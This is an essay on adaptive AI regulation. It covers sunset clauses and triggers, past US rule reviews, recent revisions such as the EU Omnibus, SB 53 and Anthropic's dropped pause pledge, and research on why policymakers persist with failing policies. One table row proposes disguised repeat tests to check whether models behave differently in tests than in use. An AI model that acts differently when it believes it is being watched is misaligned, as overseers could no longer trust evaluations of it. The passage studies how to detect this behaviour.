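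| Models behave the same in tests and in use | Repeat tests disguised as ordinary use | Results differ for one model in ten | Disguised tests become standard | Laboratories, at their next test |
| Small developers can afford the tests | Closures among firms just above the Act's size limit, compared with those just below | Five more closures a year | A public fund pays for small firms' tests | Finance ministry, from money already set aside |
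| The Act prevents incidents | Change in the incident rate of tested models, compared with slightly smaller exempt ones | No relative improvement after three years | Compulsory tests lapse in six months unless parliament votes to keep them | Parliament, if it wants to keep them |

A national statistics office would publish the indicators, so that the regulator would not be judging its own success. The first four responses repair the Act and need no vote. The last response, the only one that can end the Act, depends on the slowest indicator, and parliament could keep the tests if reviewers found another explanation for the figures.

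### Who has to act for a law to change

Legislators can build revision into a law in several ways, and the differences matter most when nobody does anything.

| Device | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The law ends |
| Scheduled review | Someone must report on the law by a set date, and the legislature decides what to do | The law stays as it is |
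| Pilot | The law applies in a limited area or for a limited time, and the legislature must extend it | The trial ends |
| Regulatory sandbox | Companies try out products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed | The general rules stay as they are |
| Delegated technical standards | The law sets the aims, and a regulator or technical body can change the details without a vote | The old details remain |
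| Trigger with an automatic response | A set value of an indicator starts a set change, which opponents must stop | The change goes ahead |

To see how much the default can matter, take the earlier law with a 75 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 25 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Count only what happens after a review has revealed which kind of law it is, and suppose that parliament is so busy or divided that it gets round to a vote only half the time. With a scheduled review, a good law always survives, but so does a harmful one half the time. The expected result is

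0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 0.5 × 20 = 5.

A sunset clause always ends a harmful law, but it also ends a good one half the time. The expected result is 0.75 × 0.5 × 10, or 3.75 units. The review is better here, but the sunset clause would be better if the possible harm were more than 30 units. Parliament should therefore choose the default that does less damage when Parliament fails to act.

A sunset clause ends a law unless legislators renew it, but it does not require them to look at evidence. The US ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 also had expiry dates, and Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. Both clauses worked as written, but neither outcome shows whether the law had worked.

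Technical standards are easier to change because they need no vote. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Act left many details to this voluntary code, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft. The Act also provides for a panel of 60 independent experts, barred from ties to AI providers, who can alert the EU's AI Office to new dangers.

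Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for rules on these models, and he accepts that enforcement had not yet tested the system when he wrote. This kind of flexibility also depends on companies' cooperation. More than twenty providers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### How often regulators revise old rules

In the United States, promises to revisit old rules have been much more common than revisions. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing regulations. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found a public account of the results for only one of these efforts, Bush's 90-day review in 1992, but Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on it, wrote that it was "difficult to pinpoint specific changes that resulted".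 In 2002 the public nominated 71 rules for review, and the White House budget office selected 23 for agencies to defend in writing. The office had evidently dropped the effort by 2004.

McCray and colleagues collected 32 US initiatives for revising rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment. They looked for what they call planned adaptation, which requires committing in advance to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and making an organised effort to produce new evidence for the re-evaluation. They ruled out over half the initiatives before applying this definition, either because they could not confirm that the initiatives had happened or because the initiatives dealt only with minor matters. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

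Some of the remaining agencies changed rules without learning anything about their effects, while others learned about the effects but did not change the rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no study that had led to a change.

Only five programmes did both, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards every five years, and a committee of outside scientists checks the evidence before officials consider the standard. When studies showed that small particles were the most harmful, the agency stopped measuring total soot and dust and set limits for particles under 10 micrometres, and later for those under 2.5.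 For other pollutants, it has relaxed some standards and tightened others. But it repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered them.

Investigations, rather than a timetable, prompt changes to aircraft safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board studies every civil aviation accident, along with near misses, and advises the authorities that make the rules on what to change. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board has issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80 per cent of them.

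In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. McCray and colleagues also observe that the pressure for these arrangements came from outside the agencies. They suggest that agencies are reluctant to adopt them because companies may put off complying with a rule that could soon change, reopening a decision can look weak, and there is little money for re-examining old rules when new ones are waiting. The nutrition reviews became irregular once their sponsors cut the regular funding, which is a reason to fund the Testing Act's surveys in the Act itself.

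The survey is good evidence that promises of review are often not kept. It is weaker evidence that planned adaptation improves results, because the researchers did not compare the five programmes with similar fixed rules. They also searched informally, so they may have missed some successes. Their strongest argument for planned adaptation is that if everyone regards a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it was right.

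### Four recent revisions of AI policy

AI policies have certainly changed, but none of four prominent revisions seems to have followed from a measurement of what the policy had achieved.

**The EU's Omnibus.** In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical standards or guidance they needed to comply. For systems used in areas such as hiring, they would start on 2 December 2027 at the latest. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that finished standards would not have started this countdown without the Commission's decision. According to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, companies could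 not rely on a fixed start date because the Commission could have started the countdown early.

The final law dropped the trigger and kept the latest date. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new evidence was that the standards were late, with the full set not expected before December 2026. The delay was a good reason to doubt that companies could comply on time, but it was not evidence of whether the duties would do good or harm, since they had never applied.

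Companies with high-risk systems gained 16 months or, for AI inside regulated products, a year. Those that had already paid to comply gained less, and people whom the systems assess for jobs or loans will wait longer for protection. If the Commission had confirmed the standards in January 2027, the duties for hiring systems would have taken effect that July under the original trigger. In that case, the fixed date gave companies certainty but delayed protection by up to five months. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Omnibus also tightened the rules by adding new prohibited practices.

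**New York's LOADinG Act.** This law began in June 2023 as a bill requiring state agencies to disclose their automated decision-making systems, assess the impact before using them and, for certain uses, have a human review the decisions. The sponsor added job protections three days before the bill passed in June 2024. Legislators then amended the law three times. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that they repeatedly enacted and repealed the accountability rules before these could take effect. By February 2026 they had extended the job protections from state agencies to nearly every public employer.

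The accountability rules were repealed before they applied, so evidence about how they worked could not have prompted the repeal. The negotiations left little public record, so the reasons are hard to establish. Public employees gained protection, agencies avoided duties to assess and disclose, and people affected by automated decisions lost safeguards.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes the job protections, also argues that they will prevent almost any productivity gain from AI. It cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by 14 per cent. The study suggests what New York might lose, but does not measure the law's effects. Agencies may still find uses for AI that leave existing duties with their staff.

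**The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic.** Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, citing national security, but lifted the restriction within weeks through informal negotiations. A quick reversal limits the damage if a restriction is mistaken. But they describe no new assessment of the models, so it is unclear whether the danger had been overstated, Anthropic had reduced it, or officials had accepted it in return for something else.

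Anthropic and its customers regained access, and officials learned they could get concessions without a new law. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. If the original order had stated which test result would end it, outsiders could have judged whether the reversal was justified.

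Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The revised policy relies more on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

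Anthropic's original pledge had an indicator, a trigger and a prepared response, but the company that had to act could also rewrite the rule. The new condition depends on competitors rather than on how dangerous the models are. This has some logic, since a pause by one company may do little good if others carry on, as Holden Karnofsky argued when he defended working at Anthropic. But a fast-moving race was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge, and a company with competitors close behind gains commercially when it no longer has to stop. Outsiders who had relied on the pledge lost a fixed standard for judging the company.

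### The cost of flexibility

A commitment influences other people only if they expect it to hold. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed how a government can lose by choosing what seems best at each moment. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to build. Even if it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there, people know that protecting the houses will be the best choice once there are enough of them, so they build anyway. The government would do better if it could bind itself to refuse.

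The same can happen with a deadline for AI rules. Suppose preparing for a new duty costs a company $10 million, while being unprepared when the duty applies costs it $25 million in rushed work and fines. If the government postpones the duty, an unprepared company pays nothing. The company should therefore prepare only if it thinks the duty has more than a 40 per cent chance of applying on time. A postponement may lower its estimate for the next deadline. If many companies then stop preparing, their lack of readiness becomes an argument for postponing again.

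Reviews also give people who lost the first argument another chance to win. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups avoid reopening rules because companies can better afford to contest them repeatedly. If a useful provision has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each review, it has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. Repeated reviews also make bad provisions less likely to survive, so frequent reviews help only if evidence influences the outcome more than money does.

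Companies already try to shape revisions. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with US lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce AI rules, because quick fixes otherwise pile up on laws written for other purposes. An agency with its own engineers might depend less on companies for evidence, though it would also give lobbyists a permanent body to influence.

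### Fixing the triggers in advance

One reply is that a policy can be both flexible and binding if its makers commit to how it will change. Kydland and Prescott argue against leaving each decision to judgement at the time, but their argument does not rule out a policy that sets out in advance how it will respond to events. Suppose a law postpones its duties only if the technical standards are late. If the company in the example puts the chance of that at 20 per cent, it still has good reason to prepare.

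A trigger for revising a policy works only if the people who benefit from the revision cannot set it off themselves. Companies' own experts help to write European technical standards, so a rule that postpones duties whenever standards are late gives some of those experts a reason to work slowly. A better rule would let the Commission impose its own temporary specifications if the standards were late. Whoever decides whether a trigger has been reached should also be independent, like the scientists who review air pollution standards.

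The trigger must be hard to change, or the commitment is no stronger than the pause pledge. A parliament usually can't bind its successors, but it can make departures from its policy slower and more visible. For example, the Testing Act could provide that any change to a trigger takes effect only after two years. A government alarmed by this year's figures could still amend the law openly, but it couldn't quietly move the threshold to avoid acting on them. A company could adopt a similar notice period for its safety commitments and write it into contracts with customers, who could sue for breach.

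Even well-chosen triggers cover only the failures that someone has imagined. Dewar accepts that planners cannot imagine them all, so an adaptive policy also needs a way to reassess everything when something unexpected happens. This brings back some discretion, and with it some of the problem that fixed triggers were meant to solve. The Testing Act could limit that discretion by allowing an unscheduled reassessment only when independent reviewers publish evidence of an effect that was not on the original list. A complaint about costs that parliament had already counted would not qualify.

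## Why people and organisations keep going, and what helps them stop

Independent reviewers can publish clear evidence of harm and still fail to persuade the people who have to act on it. In experiments, officials and politicians often misread figures that conflict with their politics. Organisations that read the figures correctly may still carry on as before.

### Misreading the figures

Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development. One question showed four numbers and asked which of two conclusions they supported. A fifth of the staff read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream. The rest read that they came from a comparison of places that had or had not raised the minimum wage, as in this version:

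| | Incomes of the poorest rose | Incomes of the poorest fell |
|---|---|---|
| Places that raised the minimum wage | 223 | 75 |
| Places that did not | 107 | 21 |

Incomes rose in 75 per cent of the places that raised the minimum wage and in 84 per cent of those that didn't, so the figures suggest that raising it didn't help. But the 223 places where incomes rose after an increase stand out, and they give the opposite impression. When the numbers were about the minimum wage, 45 per cent of staff chose the right conclusion, which is worse than guessing, compared with 65 per cent when they were about skin cream.

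Political views explain part of that gap. Staff who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral staff to answer correctly when the data showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor. Those who most strongly favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to answer correctly when the data showed that it helped. Both effects are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics, and some of the rest may be because the minimum-wage question had a more complicated story.

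Elected politicians make similar mistakes. In 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to judge which of two suppliers of a public service had more satisfied users, and 954 took part. When the suppliers had neutral names, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly. When the suppliers were labelled "public" and "private", 84 to 98 per cent of councillors whose views matched the result chose correctly, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views the result most contradicted.

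The same researchers tested whether more evidence would help councillors read the results accurately. Some councillors saw one set of results and others saw three or five, all favouring the same supplier. Where the private supplier did better, the gap in accuracy between councillors who welcomed the result and those who didn't grew from 28 to 50 percentage points with more evidence. Those who welcomed it became more accurate, while the others hardly changed. Where the public supplier did better, the growth in the gap could have been due to chance. A longer report may therefore do little to convince people who dislike its conclusion, though the experiment doesn't establish that more evidence makes them worse at reading the results.

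Incident figures for an AI law would look much like these numbers, with counts of good and bad outcomes in two groups of different sizes. A campaigner who had spent years on the law could easily make an honest mistake in reading them.

### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far people change their minds. Their 400 participants were policymakers, aid-agency staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each guessed by how many percentage points a programme would raise school enrolment, saw invented results that were better or worse than the guess, and then guessed again. The weight a person gives to the new results is

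*k* = (new guess − old guess) / (new results − old guess).

Someone who expected 3 points, saw results of 5 and moved to 4 has a *k* of 0.5. In one analysis, *k* was 0.17 higher on average for people who had received good news. When Vivalt and Coville excluded people with a *k* below 0 or above 1, the difference shrank to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Experiments with other groups have found no preference for good news, or even the reverse, so this bias is less certain than the misreading of political data.

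Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. In a simulation based on these errors, a typical participant who read six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points and be too confident in that estimate. An ideal reasoner would expect 4.1 points. An error of that size would rarely change a decision by itself.

Policymakers started out expecting larger benefits than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to new evidence, so putting researchers in charge might not remove the biases in how people respond to it.

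### Cities that tested letters and then dropped them

An organisation can understand a result and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, such as a simpler reminder about unpaid traffic fines. Most of the messages were new, and the rest were revisions of ones the city already sent. They should have been easy to adopt, because they were cheap and city staff had helped to design them. From 2021 the researchers asked each department whether it was using the tested version, and the answer was yes in only 27 per cent of cases.

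| Result of the trial | Share of messages that cities adopted |
|---|---|
| Seemed to make things worse | 25% |
| Seemed to help, but not significantly | 25% |
| Helped significantly | 30% |

Adoption depended much more on whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages but only 6 of 52 new messages. Somebody had to arrange for a new message to go out again, and usually nobody did. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities achieved only a third of the improvement they could have had by adopting everything that worked.

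They attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. The same inertia could keep a harmful AI law in place, because the law already has staff, forms and deadlines, and continues unless somebody stops it. This goes beyond their finding, since they measured whether cities adopted new practices, not whether cities dropped old ones. Some of the messages may also have seemed harmful only by chance.

### Escalation of commitment

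People sometimes invest more in a failing course of action because of what they have already invested. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Suppose a funder has spent $8 million on a campaign for an AI law, and another $2 million would bring a 10 per cent chance of a result worth $10 million. That chance is worth only $1 million, so the funder should stop. The $8 million is gone either way, but stopping means admitting that it achieved nothing.

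Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive. Half chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million for research, while the others learned that somebody else had chosen. All the students then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly, and decided how much of another $20 million to give it. Students who had made the choice themselves and saw it fail gave the division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million.

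A struggling division may need more money, so giving it more isn't always a mistake. But students who had made the earlier choice themselves gave over $3 million more than students who only saw the same failure, so the division's needs cannot explain the difference.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had uneven results. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one mixed result and one failure. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that, on average, people escalate more when they made the first decision and when they have already spent more. Much of this research uses hypothetical decisions, so it is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how often it keeps real policies going.

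There is less evidence about policy professionals. *The Biases of Policymakers*, a conference summary of research on development staff by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports that past spending influenced decisions, but their 2019 paper gives no figures for this. The 2019 paper does show that staff took more risks when a choice looked like a loss. In the experiment's scenario, a disease was about to infect 12,000 people. One group could save 4,000 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 22 per cent gambled. The other group had the same options, described as deaths. Either 8,000 people would certainly die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would, and 65 per cent gambled. A team that sees its failing policy as a loss may likewise take another risk to rescue it rather than end it.

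Persistence can also be good for a person's reputation. In four experiments and a replication by Umphres (2020), 2,754 US adults rated people who carried on after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who didn't. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Someone who rightly ends a failing programme may therefore damage their reputation.

### Pressures in a small, new field

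People in AI policy face pressures that Staw's students did not, although there is little evidence of how much these distort their judgement. One is dependence on a small number of funders. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long provided a large share of the philanthropic funding for AI safety. An organisation that finds fault with a project Coefficient Giving supports may worry about its own next grant, even if the funder would welcome the criticism. A think tank that opposes regulation and depends on a few technology companies has the same problem.

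Organisations in a small field also share a reputation. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the scandal damaged groups whose only connection to it was that they had received grants from its founder or belonged to the same social circle. People who have seen this happen have a reason to keep a colleague's failure quiet.

Coalitions also put pressure on their members to keep going. A campaign for an AI law may bring together trade unions, child-safety groups and people who fear human extinction, though they agree on little else. If one of them says publicly that the law is driving small firms out of business, the others may refuse to help it with its next bill.

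People also fear that admitting harm will help their opponents. Groups on both sides of the regulation debate now spend heavily on US elections, and if one side admitted that a testing rule did harm, its opponents could quote the admission in an advertisement against all testing rules. A company that opposed a rule would have a similar reason to keep quiet about an accident the rule might have prevented.

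These fears are reasonable, but once outsiders expect an organisation to conceal its failures, they will also suspect its harmless programmes. Suppose that an organisation runs 100 programmes, of which 20 do harm. It publishes evaluations of 64 harmless programmes and none of the harmful ones, which leaves 36 unreported, 20 of them harmful. An outsider who knew the organisation's habits should therefore put the chance that any unreported programme is harmful at about 56 per cent. If the organisation published its failures, it would protect the reputation of the 16 harmless programmes it had not yet evaluated.

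### What would change your mind

Many people who advise on decisions suggest writing down beforehand what would change your mind. A funder might write that it will regard a campaign as harmful if, by June 2028, support for AI safety bills has fallen by ten points more among one party's voters than among the other's. The funder can't quietly forget a specific number and date the way it could forget a promise to "follow the evidence".

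The evidence for this comes mostly from medicine, where researchers have had to register the main outcome of many trials in advance since about 2000. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported that among large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 had found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not have caused the drop, but the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously been able to choose a favourable outcome after seeing the data. There is little evidence beyond practitioners' advice that it helps to keep private notes about what would change one's mind.

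People who set a stopping condition also decide in advance what they will do if the bad result arrives. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Staw tested several ways to reduce escalation in a role-played marketing decision. Setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the product missed it, was among the most effective. Making failure less threatening also helped, as did judging people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. However, the participants had no jobs or allies to lose, and they couldn't rewrite the target, whereas Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

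### Imagining failure beforehand

In a premortem, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. Before a vote on the hypothetical Testing Act, its supporters could imagine a newspaper report from 2032 that the Act had increased serious incidents, and explain how that happened. This lets a junior member who would hesitate to criticise the plan raise a danger without seeming disloyal.

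Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method in 2010 with a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Participants who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. The experiment did not test whether premortems make plans work better or lead people to stop failing projects sooner. Advocates often claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at finding reasons for it. That figure goes back to a 1989 laboratory study of how people explain events, which did not follow real projects.

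A premortem takes only an afternoon, so this evidence may be enough to justify doing one. But it happens before anyone has results, so it can't replace deciding what to do with them.

### Who judges the results

A large field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make outside evaluators more honest. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that their clients met the limits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published a study of 473 of these factories in 2013. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory's pollution as within the limits, and the factories then polluted less.

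The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. But it does show that an outside auditor isn't necessarily independent. This is a reason to worry about letting AI companies pay the evaluators who check their models, as the leaked draft bill would have done.

Another remedy is to have someone other than a programme's author decide whether to continue it. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found that it reduced escalation under some conditions. Staw and two colleagues found supporting evidence in a study of 132 California banks, which were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. The departures were not random, however, so banks already in trouble may have replaced their managers and written off their loans at about the same time.

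The new judge can also be biased. An official who takes over a rival's programme may gain by calling it a failure, and a new government often wants to repeal its predecessor's laws whatever the evidence shows. Parliament could reduce both biases by appointing the judge before the results arrive and giving that person no other role in the programme.

Discussing the evidence with others has helped modestly. Banuri and colleagues gave the minimum-wage problem to 81 development economists, first alone and later in pairs. The pairs answered correctly about 12 per cent more often, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of whether outcomes were described as gains or losses. In another Danish experiment, politicians who had to justify their judgement relied more on their existing attitudes. Asking a minister to defend a law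 in public could therefore make the minister less willing to see its faults.

The way evaluators present results can also help. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of how reliable a result was when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval. A regulator could present results this way at almost no cost.

### How No Lean Season ended

In northern Bangladesh, many farm labourers have little work or income in the months before the rice harvest. In an experiment, Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered households $8.50, roughly the price of a bus ticket, if someone travelled to look for work. The offer led 22 per cent of households to send someone who would otherwise have stayed, and their families could afford to consume more. The charity Evidence Action built No Lean Season, a programme of travel loans, on this result. In 2017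 GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named the programme one of its top charities.

Evidence Action ran the programme on a much larger scale that year, alongside a randomised trial that found no increase in migration, income or consumption. In November 2018 the charity announced the result and stopped seeking more money for the programme, and GiveWell took the programme off the list. Evidence Action had already revised the programme for another round of testing, but in June 2019 it shut No Lean Season down. It cited the disappointing evidence, the other work it would have to forgo if it continued, and allegations of financial impropriety that had ended its relationship with its local partner.

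Without the control group, Evidence Action might have taken the programme for a success, because its records would have shown plenty of borrowers leaving to find work. Researchers later found that loan officers had tended to lend to people who would have migrated anyway.

Evidence Action could also stop No Lean Season without threatening its own survival, because it had larger programmes for deworming and safe water. It ran No Lean Season in a unit for testing new ideas, where people expected some of them to fail. GiveWell, its most important supporter, praised the charity's openness and continued to recommend its deworming programme.

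We can't tell whether the trial alone would have ended the programme, because the trouble with the partner came at about the same time. Revising the programme after a bad result was reasonable, even though it can look like escalation, because an earlier experiment had succeeded and the charity tested the new version instead of assuming it would work.

AI policy groups will find the No Lean Season example hard to copy. They rarely have a control group, and many work on a single issue, so an organisation that concluded its main law did harm might have to close. It is also easier to admit that a programme was ineffective, as the trial found No Lean Season to be, than that it made people worse off. Funders could make stopping easier by promising to pay staff for some months after an organisation closes a failed project, though nobody seems to have tested this in AI policy.

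### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of large AI models, in August 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that a rule based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the California Report in June 2025. Wiener had by then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and in July he added duties that the report had recommended. Newsom signed it that September.

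| Subject | SB 1047 | The experts' report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models or developers | Models above a level of computing power and cost | Combine computing power with other measures | Models above the same level of computing power, with more duties for developers with high revenue |
| Public safety plans | Required | Favoured more transparency | Required |
| Incident reports | Required | Recommended | Required |
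| Independent audits | Required every year from 2026 | Favoured outside assessment | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | Did not recommend one | No |

If Wiener was learning from evidence, we would expect the new bill to follow the experts' advice even where the companies disliked it, whereas a response to defeat would leave out whatever had drawn the most opposition. He needed a bill that Newsom would sign, because the legislature had not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

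Most of the table fits both explanations, because the experts recommended transparency and the companies objected to it less than to liability or a ban. Audits help to separate the two, because the experts favoured outside assessment but legislators removed audits from SB 53 before the final vote. That decision looks political, as does keeping the threshold for computing power even though Newsom had criticised a similar one in his veto. The additional test based on revenue is closer to the experts' advice.

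Wiener therefore probably rewrote the bill because it had been defeated, and took some of the new content from the experts. He couldn't have learned from SB 1047's effects, because it never became law. The experts drew on earlier cases from other industries and on what companies had disclosed about their models. This evidence could improve a bill, but it couldn't show whether SB 1047 would have done harm.

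SB 53 won't show whether SB 1047 would have driven AI developers out of California, as critics warned, because it leaves out the duties that worried developers most. If developers stay, supporters of SB 1047 may still claim that the warning was wrong. Both sides could learn more by publishing forecasts about SB 53 itself, such as how many developers will move their headquarters by 2028.

Wiener deserves some credit for admitting that SB 53 should have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But he had wanted a stronger law, so it is easier for him to admit that this one does too little than to admit that it does harm. A better test of whether he or his opponents can change course would be how they respond to evidence that contradicts what they wanted in 2024.
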